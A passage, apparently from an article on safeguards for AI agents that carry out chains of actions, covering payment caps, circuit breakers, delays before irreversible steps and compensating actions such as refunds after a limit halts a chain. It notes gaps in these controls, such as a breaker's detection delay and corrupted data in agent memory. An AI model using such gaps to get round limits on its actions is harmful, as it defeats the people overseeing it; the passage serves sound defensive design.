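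Circuit breakers take time to detect a problem. If the payment run sends one $4,800 payment per second and the breaker takes a minute to trip, 60 payments totaling $288,000 may go out first. A cap applied before each payment doesn't have this delay. An attacker could also trip a breaker to stop legitimate payments, so a breaker should halt only the affected kind of action where possible.

A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume. The delay works only if someone who would recognise the mistake hears about the action in time. If a supplier's bank account has been changed, that means notifying the supplier through its old contact details. The system should also check the approval again when the delay ends. Most steps don't need a delay, and delaying all of them would make the chain too slow to be useful.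 An agent can prepare a payment immediately and wait only before sending it.

### Undoing earlier steps

When a limit stops a chain halfway, the completed steps stay in effect. A compensating action is a later step that counteracts an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge. Suppose an agent books a flight for $600 and a hotel for $400, and then finds that the conference is full. The system cancels the bookings in reverse order, first the hotel and then the flight. The hotel refunds everything, but the airline keeps a $150 fee, so cancelling both bookings doesn't recover all the money.

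To do this reliably, the system has to record each completed step and how to compensate for it before moving on. The compensating actions should be idempotent, because they may time out and need a retry. They also need permission to run. The Compositor allows no further calls after it ends a session, so the agent couldn't cancel the hotel. Separate software would have to cancel it, with permission only to carry out the recorded compensations.

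Hidden workflows make compensation much harder, because reversing the agent's edit doesn't reverse the changes it triggered. In the asset example from World of Workflows, removing the extra assets wouldn't restore the user's security clearance. In the supplier chain, putting back the old account number wouldn't recall a payment and could cause another one, since the accounting software releases held invoices whenever the bank details change. A company should therefore test its compensating actions on a copy of the whole chain, like any other edit.

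Some steps have no effective compensation. A fraudster may have withdrawn the money, and a recipient can't forget a salary they have read. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo whatever someone did with the old one. Deleted data is recoverable only if a copy survives. Jing and colleagues list reversible execution as a direction for future research, along with recovery after corrupted information enters an agent's memory or shared records. An agent may act on that information many times before anyone removes it.

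Designers usually put irreversible steps, such as cancelling an old insurance policy, after every other step that could fail. This doesn't work when a chain has two irreversible steps that could each fail, such as paying a supplier and deleting the only copy of a file, because the first can't be undone if the second fails.
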